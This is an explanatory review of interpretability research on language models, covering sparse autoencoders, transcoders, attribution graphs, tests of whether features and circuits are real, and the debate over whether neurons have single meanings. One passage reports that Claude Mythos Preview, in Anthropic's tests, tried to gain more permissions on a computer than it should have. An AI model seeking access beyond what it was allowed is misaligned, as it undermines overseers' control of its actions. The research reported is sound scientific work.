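Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In one example, the width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model starts a new one.

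The model has internal counterparts to the short program's variables, but does not store them as ordinary numbers. Ten features respond to the character count, each over its own range, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one and 45 to 65 for another. Averaging the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150 gives 150 points along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation between these points. A straight line would hold the same information in one dimension, but would make neighbouring counts harder to tell apart.

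The model also has a curve for the line width. Certain attention heads compare the two curves by rotating one to line up with the other at a fixed offset. Each of these heads responds strongly when the number of characters left on the line falls within a certain range. Together, several heads with different offsets estimate this number more precisely. The model stores the estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum can separate words that fit from words that don't.

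Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve for the character count in two ways. Deleting the directions that contain it had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. They also edited the count in the "aluminum" example by replacing the activity in the six dimensions with the average for a different count, which changed whether the model started a new line. These tests show that the model uses the curve, mainly to decide where to break lines.

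The short program alone would have been a poor guide to the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for quantities they had guessed in advance and made little progress, because the model did not represent those quantities cleanly. They found the right ones using an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which. The graph splits the calculation into many small pieces, a drawback they call a "complexity tax". A description using curves is shorter, but it takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for known quantities such as a count.

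T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in publicly available models. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7 per cent of line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent, so size was not the main factor in performance. In the stronger models, the curve was smooth and three dimensions captured at least 93.9 per cent of the variation. The layer where the count was easiest to read ranged from 3 to 18 depending on the model, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku the count was already clear after the first layers.

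T-Tech did not edit the models' activity, so its results don't show that the models use the curves. Its test also wrapped every line at 150 characters. With a fixed width, the number of characters so far nearly determines the number left, so a curve that follows one will also follow the other. Varying the width, as the study of Claude did, would show which of the two these models represent.

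## Extracting sparse features and circuits from language models

The formulas that Tan and colleagues fitted to MLP layers were short, but nobody could say what their variables stood for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for variables that people can name, such as "this text is in Arabic". With enough of these variables, researchers can try to describe the steps a language model takes to reach an answer.

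### Why single neurons are hard to read

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a small transformer with one MLP layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so its activity alone doesn't show which of these is present. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the network represents features as overlapping patterns across its neurons. This can work because most features are absent from most text, so few of the patterns are in use at once.

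Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons still responded to several unrelated things, because training favours a lower loss and mixing can achieve it. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for the first kind, the model predicts that token perfectly but guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for the first two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

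They concluded that changing a language model's design cannot make its neurons fully interpretable. (Korznikov and colleagues later made neurons much more interpretable by limiting how many are active, but needed eight times as many neurons.) Bricken and colleagues instead left the trained model unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to re-express its activity as sparse features.

### The arithmetic of a sparse autoencoder

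An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the neurons' activity x into a longer list of feature strengths f, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activity from them:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + f3·d3 + …

Here W is a table of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and each d is the direction of one feature, meaning the pattern of neuron activity that it stands for. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

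loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature cost something.

Suppose a model stores three features in two neurons, with these directions:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Basketball | (1, 0) |
| French | (0, 1) |
| Computer code | (−0.6, −0.8) |

For simplicity, this example sets the constants to zero and uses the same directions for the encoder and decoder. For the activity (−3, −4), the encoder computes −3 for basketball, −4 for French, and (−3)(−0.6) + (−4)(−0.8) = 5 for code. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, and the decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−3, −4). The SAE thus describes the activity of two active neurons with one feature.

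Strengths of 3, 4 and 10 would rebuild the same activity, but with λ at 0.1 their penalty is 1.7, compared with 0.5 for code alone, so training favours the shorter description. The SAE would also learn to understate the feature slightly because of the penalty, since a strength of 4.95 gives an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495, which total less than 0.5.

The method can give wrong results when overlapping features occur together. Basketball at strength 2 and code at strength 5 add up to (−1, −4), but the encoder outputs only code, at strength 3.8. Some later SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed rule. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

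### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues trained their main SAE, which had 4,096 features for the 512 neurons, on eight billion samples of activity. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of languages, so someone examining neurons one by one would have missed the feature. An SAE trained on a second transformer, which differed from the first only in its random starting weights, had a very similar feature.

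The team had picked those examples because they were easy to analyse. To judge typical features, one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at weak as well as strong activity, because a neuron that seems to have one meaning when it is most active often has several when it is less active. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he could not even guess what the feature or neuron stood for, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

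The human ratings are weak evidence because they came from a single member of the team, but features also did better than neurons in an automated test. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then used it to guess which tokens that feature or neuron makes more likely. Its guesses were right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where chance was 50 per cent. This gap is much smaller than the one in the human ratings. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) independently applied SAEs to transformers with more than one layer.

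When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. This figure counts every feature, whether or not a person can make sense of it, so it doesn't measure how much of the layer people understand. An SAE with 131,072 features kept 94.5 per cent, but it used 256 features for every neuron.

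A dictionary also has no natural size. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. In one large dictionary, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

In 2024 Anthropic extended the work to a commercial model. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison recalls the work's most popular product, "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one feature. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts that enthusiasm then faded, partly because features that had seemed precise looked vaguer on closer inspection.

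### Transcoders

An SAE shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder, the kind of network Olah used in his toy model, can help because it imitates an MLP layer, so its few active features can replace the layer's neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders for two Anthropic models, a small one with 18 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature reads the running vector at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

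features at layer m = JumpReLU(W_m × running vector at layer m)

predicted MLP output at layer n = sum over layers m ≤ n of (D_mn × features at layer m)

JumpReLU keeps a number above a threshold and sets anything lower to zero. W_m and D_mn are tables of weights. As in an SAE, the loss combines the squared error with a sparsity penalty, but this penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it is closer to counting the active features than to adding up their strengths.

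Cross-layer transcoders give shorter descriptions because each feature can write to several layers. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder needed only features in the first layer. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the model itself may go through the repeated steps, in which case the shorter description omits part of the mechanism.

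Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had ten million features and chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with at least 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. The reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7 per cent, with an average of 235 active per token.

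### Building an attribution graph

A replacement model that often disagrees with the original can't reliably explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust it to fit one prompt at a time and draw an attribution graph, the kind of diagram Gurnee and colleagues used to study line breaks.

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights. These stay frozen from then on, as do the numbers by which the model divides its vectors to normalise them.
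2. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. The adjusted model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, whatever the quality of the transcoder.
3. They calculate the influence of each active feature on each later one. Freezing makes this simple, because the contributions just add up. A feature with strength 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a later feature contributes 2 to it.
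4. They prune the graph by removing features and connections with little influence on the answer.
5. They read examples of text that activate the remaining features, label them, and group features that play the same role. In one prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different forms. Only its first letter matters there, so they become one group.

For one prompt that asks for an acronym, pruning had these effects:

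| Pruning | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 236 | 0.87 |
| Light | 137 | 0.83 |
| Default | 55 | 0.70 |
| Heavy | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph, rather than from error terms or anything the pruning removed. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues tried several ways to group the nodes automatically, but none was good enough. Outside researchers can produce graphs for other models with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source package on PyPI, if transcoders for those models exist.

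### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly continues the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital. The "Texas" features and the capital-naming features then activate features that promote the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that operates alongside these steps.

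The researchers tested the account by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model answered with something other than a capital. They then built a second graph, for Oakland, and replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with the California features from that graph. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

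The last result is strong evidence that an intermediate step about the state affects the answer, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. The suppression tests are somewhat less precise than the term suggests, because Lindsey and colleagues pushed features to negative values rather than just switching them off, and such values may never occur in normal use.

### How much the graphs leave out

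Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The error terms are unexplained. In one example graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37 per cent traced back to the prompt. The share can be far lower on unusual text. When a user scrambled the spelling and capitals of a request for malware, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

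Freezing attention hides other steps. For the passage about Aunt Sally, the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the predicted "Sally". It omits the step that matches the second "Aunt" with the first, which older methods had already found and which is the part that needs explaining. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer B to the tokens after "(B)" but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later developed a way to explain attention weights by pairs of interacting features and added this information to the graphs.

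The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for declining to answer. To explain why the model confidently makes up an answer, researchers have to ask why the features for declining were inactive, and they must first think to include them.

### The length of the description

The rule "find the state that contains the city, then give its capital" fits on one line and covers every American city, whereas the graph for Dallas covers only one prompt. The graph for Oakland has the same form, which suggests a general procedure, but the researchers had to build both graphs to see the similarity.

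Describing the activity itself takes much more space. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features and 100 of them are active for one token at one layer. Since 16,384 is 2^14, each feature's number takes 14 bits, or 1,400 bits for all 100. Their order doesn't matter, which saves log2(100!), or about 525 bits, leaving about 875. Recording the features' strengths at eight bits each would add another 800. For a prompt of ten tokens in a model with 20 layers, identifying the active features takes 175,000 bits, or about 22 kilobytes, even without their strengths. Some features are much more common than others, so a more efficient code could reduce this, but the description would still be too long for a person to take in at a glance.

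The same calculation for Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder, with 235 active features out of 30 million, gives about 4,300 bits per token.

The reader also needs the dictionary. In the main SAE of Bricken and colleagues, the 4,096 directions contain about 2.1 million numbers. Most people would read the feature labels instead, but at ten words per label, a dictionary of 30 million features would need 300 million words. An SAE is therefore too large to count as a compact model by the standards used for formulas and rule lists, though its features may allow a short explanation of a particular behaviour.

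### Labels and what they miss

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers automate the work, usually by showing a language model the passages on which a feature is most active and asking what they have in common. Ameisen and colleagues used such labels as a starting point but generally found human ones more reliable. Human labels can also be wrong. In their work on addition, they took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

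A label of this kind describes when a feature is active, which may not predict its effect well. Astral Codex Ten describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active when the model tried to gain more permissions on a computer than it should have. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had helped it recognise the risk and hold back.

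In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) read feature labels directly from a model's weights, without example texts. They multiply a feature's direction by the table the model uses to score possible next tokens to find which tokens the feature makes more likely. For one feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B, the top ten tokens include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". Liu and Deng do the same with the encoder and the table for input tokens to find which words switch a feature on.

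Liu and Deng counted a feature as having a clear meaning if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and a few tokens dominated its scores. On average across layers, 24 per cent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B passed. These shares depend on the thresholds, which they set at the midpoint of one layer's scores. The labels describe real effects. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing a feature that passed nearly always changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that had failed. The typical change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for features that passed, and at most 0.13 for those that failed.

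Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and compared how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature always promoted the same tokens, the changes would all point in one direction. Few features behaved like this. A list of tokens can't describe the others, because their effects depend on the context.

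Features associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, tended to have effects that varied in a limited number of ways. Features associated with operations, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase, had much more scattered effects. This makes sense because the word to copy is different each time. "Copy what came next" could be a good short description of such a feature, but it wouldn't be obvious from lists of promoted tokens or example texts.

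A simple idea may also be spread over many features. Hoang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of features that controls which country the model assigns to a city. The search kept between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000 features, depending on the type of SAE.

### Rules over features

Ameisen and colleagues came closest to general rules in their study of addition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features handles the last digit and another estimates the size of the sum. The first group includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which supports answers ending in 5. The second group supports answers near 92, so together they favour 95.

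Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should likewise have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the answer was 91. The rule about last digits is therefore a good but incomplete approximation.

The connections between transcoder features have fixed weights, so researchers can also look for rules that hold beyond a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. The features that promote numbers ending in 5, for example, receive input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. One could write this as

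```
if a ends in 6 and b ends in 9:
    raise the scores of numbers that end in 5
```

Such rules resemble the narrow ones that Nikankin and colleagues found in single neurons, but the connections also show how one rule's output becomes the next rule's input. Ameisen and colleagues think their features are also compatible with the circles of Kantamneni and Tegmark, since a circle with period 10 tracks the last digit. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features play a prominent part in two-digit addition, so the description is far longer than the program `a + b`.

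Outside arithmetic, such rules are harder to find. With millions of features writing to the same running vector, almost every feature has some connection to every other, including to features that are never active at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out with the adjustment

adjusted connection = connection × average(s·t) / average(t)

where s and t are the strengths of the earlier and later feature. If the two are never active together, the adjusted connection is zero. This makes the strongest connections more readable, but it also hides cases in which one feature keeps another switched off.

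Features can be too narrow to serve as the terms of a rule. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A rule about when the model chooses this word would have to list several features. Larger dictionaries made the features even narrower. Sawant and Krejčí describe an emerging field of systems that turn a network's internal representations into executable logical rules.

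### Reading out words instead of features

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) starts from words, so nobody has to guess labels from examples. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the direction in internal activity that makes the model more likely to say a given word later. For "France", it measures how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the model's tendency to say "France", and averages this over many contexts. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, describes the results as concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

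The lens can reveal intermediate steps like the one about Texas. In one experiment that Astral Codex Ten describes, researchers asked a model for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. "France" appeared in the model's activity, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "China", the answer changed to match.

A few words are much easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes, but the lens covers only content that the model could put into words. According to the paper, this leaves out most of the model's processing. A list containing "France" also does not show how the model got from the tower to the country, or from the country to the euro.

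## Testing whether features and circuits describe the model

Swapping the "Texas" features for "California" ones gave good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses these features, but researchers never run such a test on most features. They usually judge an SAE by how well it rebuilds a model's activity and how sensible its labels look, and an SAE could do well on both without finding the variables the model uses. Several research groups have therefore designed tests that a wrong dictionary or circuit should fail.

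### Training the dictionary twice

SAE training starts from random numbers. If an SAE's features belong to the model, a second SAE with a different random start should find them again. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. But the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found had a close match in an SAE for a second transformer, and Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that the TopK SAE, a common type, learns much the same features each time.

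These findings can all be right, because a stable dictionary can still give unstable descriptions, as Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove. Suppose a dictionary for two neurons has four features with these directions:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| p | (1, 0) |
| q | (0, 1) |
| r | (0.6, 0.8) |
| s | (0.8, −0.6) |

The activity (2, 1) equals 2p + 1q and also equals 2r + 1s. Both descriptions are exact and use two features at the same strengths, so they have the same reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. Two training runs could therefore learn the same four directions and still differ in which features are active in a given sentence.

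Nelson and colleagues trace the instability to three properties of ordinary SAEs. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so a dictionary often uses separate features for a direction and its opposite. Directions may also overlap so much that several combinations fit equally well, as in the example. Finally, the encoder does little more than one multiplication, but finding the best sparse combination is a hard search problem even with a fixed dictionary.

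Their remedy, the identifiable SAE or iSAE, changes the design and training of a TopK SAE. One change is to allow negative strengths. They also prove that descriptions are nearly unique when the dictionary meets a condition borrowed from signal processing (together with some assumptions about which features occur together):

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

Here z is a list of feature strengths, Dz is the activity that the dictionary rebuilds from it, and δ is a small number. In the example, subtracting the second description from the first gives strengths of 2, 1, −2 and −1. Their squares add up to 10, but Dz is zero. The condition forbids this because it requires |Dz|² to be at least 10(1 − δ). A large dictionary has far too many combinations to check, so Nelson and colleagues apply the condition only to those that occur in the data.

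Two versions of the iSAE were more stable than the standard TopK SAE and rebuilt the activity more accurately. Stability is only a first requirement, since a biased method could find the same wrong features every time. Nelson and colleagues use stability because checking whether two runs agree doesn't require a list of the language model's true features, which nobody has.

### A feature with exceptions

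An SAE can also learn a feature whose label has hidden exceptions. Chanin and colleagues called one form of this fault "absorption". Suppose a model has one direction for "begins with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". When "short" appears, the activity along the two directions is (1, 1). An SAE with a feature for each direction gives both a strength of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ.

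The SAE can lower the penalty to 1.41λ by tilting its "short" feature halfway towards "begins with S". The tilted feature rebuilds (1, 1) alone at a strength of 1.41, so the "begins with S" feature stays off for "short". The "begins with S" feature still responds to "sun" and "seven". A researcher who reads the passages that activate it will see only words beginning with S, and has no reason to suspect that "short" is missing. A rule that uses this feature as a condition would fail on "short" for no visible reason.

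The same pressure produced the extra unit in Olah's toy transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite absorption as one reason they don't use learned dictionaries.

### Features in a network that has learned nothing

A feature's label can describe the text correctly without revealing anything the model has learned. One way to check is to train an SAE on a transformer with random weights. Common SAE summary scores often don't distinguish dictionaries that capture learned computation from those that capture only structure also present in a random network. One proposed explanation is that this structure comes from the text and a random network preserves it. Every word enters the network as its own vector, so an SAE might find a "freezer" feature even in a random network.

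Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but an average score over a whole dictionary doesn't identify them. A good average also means little unless it is compared with the random network's score.

Features for single words are the simplest case, because their correct label is obvious. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million features from six models for ones that respond to one word and its variants. They found 364 in GPT-2-small, or about 0.12 per cent of the model's features (the paper gives 1.48 per cent because it divides by the number of features in one layer). Of these, 91 per cent were in the first layer, where the activity still mostly records which word is present. Even for these single-word features, the automatic label contained the word only 64 per cent of the time.

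Cho and colleagues tested whether the model relies on such features by deleting them and measuring the change in the model's score for the word as a next token. They chose features whose direction closely matched the word's own vector and ran the test at every layer of seven combinations of model and SAE, 208 layers in all. Deletion lowered the word's score by a statistically significant amount in 178 of these layers.

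Most of the effects were small. About half of the features tested were for nouns that name ordinary things, and deleting one of these features lowered its word's score by 0.063 on average. If the other scores stay the same, that reduces the word's odds by about 6 per cent. For numbers, the average drop was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41 per cent. Part of the effect also follows from how the features were selected. In models that use the same table to read words and to score them, removing a direction that matches a word's vector lowers that word's score almost automatically.

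The results also depended on who had trained the SAE. With LlamaScope, a publicly available family, words recovered to within twice their original rank after the deletion in 96 to 98 per cent of cases, so a word that started in third place ended up no lower than sixth. The model recovered less well from deleting features from two other families, GemmaScope and BatchTopK. Cho and colleagues first suspected that the rule for deciding which features are active caused the difference, but changing only that rule reversed it. They now suspect the training recipe. Anyone who finds that a model needs a certain feature should therefore check the result with another family of SAEs before treating it as a fact about the model.

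### Four requirements for a circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit in two ways. They remove everything else to see whether the circuit can do the task alone (sufficiency), and they remove the circuit to see whether the model then fails (necessity). But a part can be necessary for a task without having much to do with it. Unplugging a computer stops its spreadsheet program, and also everything else. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore add two requirements:

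| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keep only the circuit. The model should still do the task. |
| Necessity | Remove the circuit. The model should fail at the task. |
| Consistency | Find a circuit for each example separately. Mostly the same parts should recur. |
| Specificity | Remove another task's circuit. This should do less damage than removing the task's own. |

They studied five models with two to four billion weights on six tasks, which included addition, Boolean logic and exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much every part of the model affected the answer and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contained the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts, and once with single MLP neurons.

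Removing any large piece of a model does some harm, so they compared each circuit with a random set of parts of the same size and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random parts − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90 per cent right, 75 per cent with random parts removed and 30 per cent with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is (75 − 30)/90, or 0.5.

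Circuits made of heads and layers were consistent across examples of the same task. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit with one method of estimating effects, EAP-IG, and 78.4 per cent with another method, RelP. The circuits were also clearly necessary for all the tasks except Boolean logic, five of the six. But they were hardly specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

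The size of the parts explains much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP layers, so a circuit containing 10 per cent of them has about 23 parts. Over nine tenths of the parts in the circuits found with EAP-IG were MLP layers, and the model has only 26 of those. Each task's circuit must therefore have included most of the MLP layers, so the circuits for different tasks were almost bound to overlap.

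The choice of method also affected the circuits more than it should. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more, on average, than changing the task did.

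The results for single neurons were almost the opposite. Removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's circuit, but the task's circuit covered only about 4 per cent of the neurons in the circuit for a single example. Li and Subramani conclude that heads and layers are too coarse to isolate how a model does one task, while neurons are too fine to describe the task in general. Learned features did not solve the problem either in preliminary tests.

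Low consistency may reflect the task more than a flaw in the circuit. The neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 should appear in the circuit for 226 − 68 but not in the circuit for 90 − 20. A model that works with many narrow rules would therefore fail this test even if every circuit were correct. The neurons that did recur, roughly a thousand per example and a small fraction of one per cent of the model, had higher necessity than the circuits of heads and layers.

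The specificity test is also limited because Li and Subramani compared lists of parts without comparing the connections between them. Two tasks that send different information through the same MLP layers would therefore count as having the same circuit. The result still applies to model editing, since cutting out the heads and layers behind one ability is likely to damage others.

### Circuits without a dictionary

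Arora and colleagues question whether circuits need learned features. They had Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents … are" and "The parent … is". Some sentences put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like … does". They used 300 pairs of sentences to look for the smallest set of neurons, or of SAE features, that controls the choice, and tested it on 40 others.

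Earlier studies found SAE features much better than neurons for describing circuits, but Arora and colleagues think those studies measured neurons in the wrong place. The earlier studies used the numbers that an MLP layer adds to the running vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' own activity instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

A better way of ranking neurons closed the rest of the gap. The ranking method is RelP, which treats the model's non-linear steps as fixed for a given sentence, much as attribution graphs do. It then scores each neuron as

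score = (activity in one sentence − activity in its partner) × effect per unit of activity

Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and each unit of activity adds 0.5 to the model's preference for "are". The neuron's score is then (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. When neurons were ranked by this score, setting all but the top 200 or so to their average activity left the model's preference for the right verb almost unchanged, and setting only those 200 to their average removed nearly all of it. Using SAE features instead of neurons gave no better results.

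Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing those neurons' activity changed the answer. Because neurons are part of the model itself, using them requires no dictionary training and leaves no error terms.

The result shows that few neurons are needed, but it doesn't show that a person can understand them. Any of the 200 might also respond to things unrelated to grammar. The count also leaves out the attention heads, which must carry information about the subject to the place where the verb comes. Choosing between singular and plural is an unusually uniform task, since every sentence depends on the same distinction. This probably explains why a single small circuit works here, while Li and Subramani found little agreement between examples of more varied tasks.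 The comparison with SAEs mainly used LlamaScope, the family whose features Cho and colleagues found easiest to do without, but further tests with Gemma models and GemmaScope supported the same conclusion.

### Cats, cars and pointed shapes

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, made the much broader claim that most neurons have one main job. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for superposition.

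Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper that presented it as a textbook case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. He now thinks it detects pointed, V-like shapes. According to Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases make the new reading persuasive, because nobody could have predicted them from the description "cats and cars". Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

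Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalisation" for the general pattern in which a neuron, as it develops, acquires new uses related to its old ones. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would think they were unrelated.

In the essay, Cammarata judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons. A neuron's range has two poles, positive and negative. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model from Alibaba, his preliminary estimate is that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

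The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading this as a rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent. The two figures concern different models, and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. A neuron that responded to legal texts when positive and to recipes when negative would count as two poles, each with a single meaning. Even for GPT-2 XL, where the model is the same, the tools improved and the standard for what counts as a single meaning may have changed. A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four points, so chance can't explain the difference, but a looser standard could explain part of it.

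Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks several of the essay's examples still look like neurons with more than one meaning.

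An ingenious reader might be able to find one meaning for any list. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter sympathetic to Cammarata, unintentionally illustrates this problem. It imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that these could all be things made in Italy. That might be what the neuron detects, or it might be a story that fits the list. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page by Christopher Potts of Stanford University, discusses complaints about rigour in interpretability research, including that advanced methods often do no better than simple data analysis. Cammarata's readings also need a simple baseline. Researchers could mix the examples from several neurons at random and count how often people or language models still find a single meaning. They could also check whether each meaning predicts the neuron's response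 to new text.

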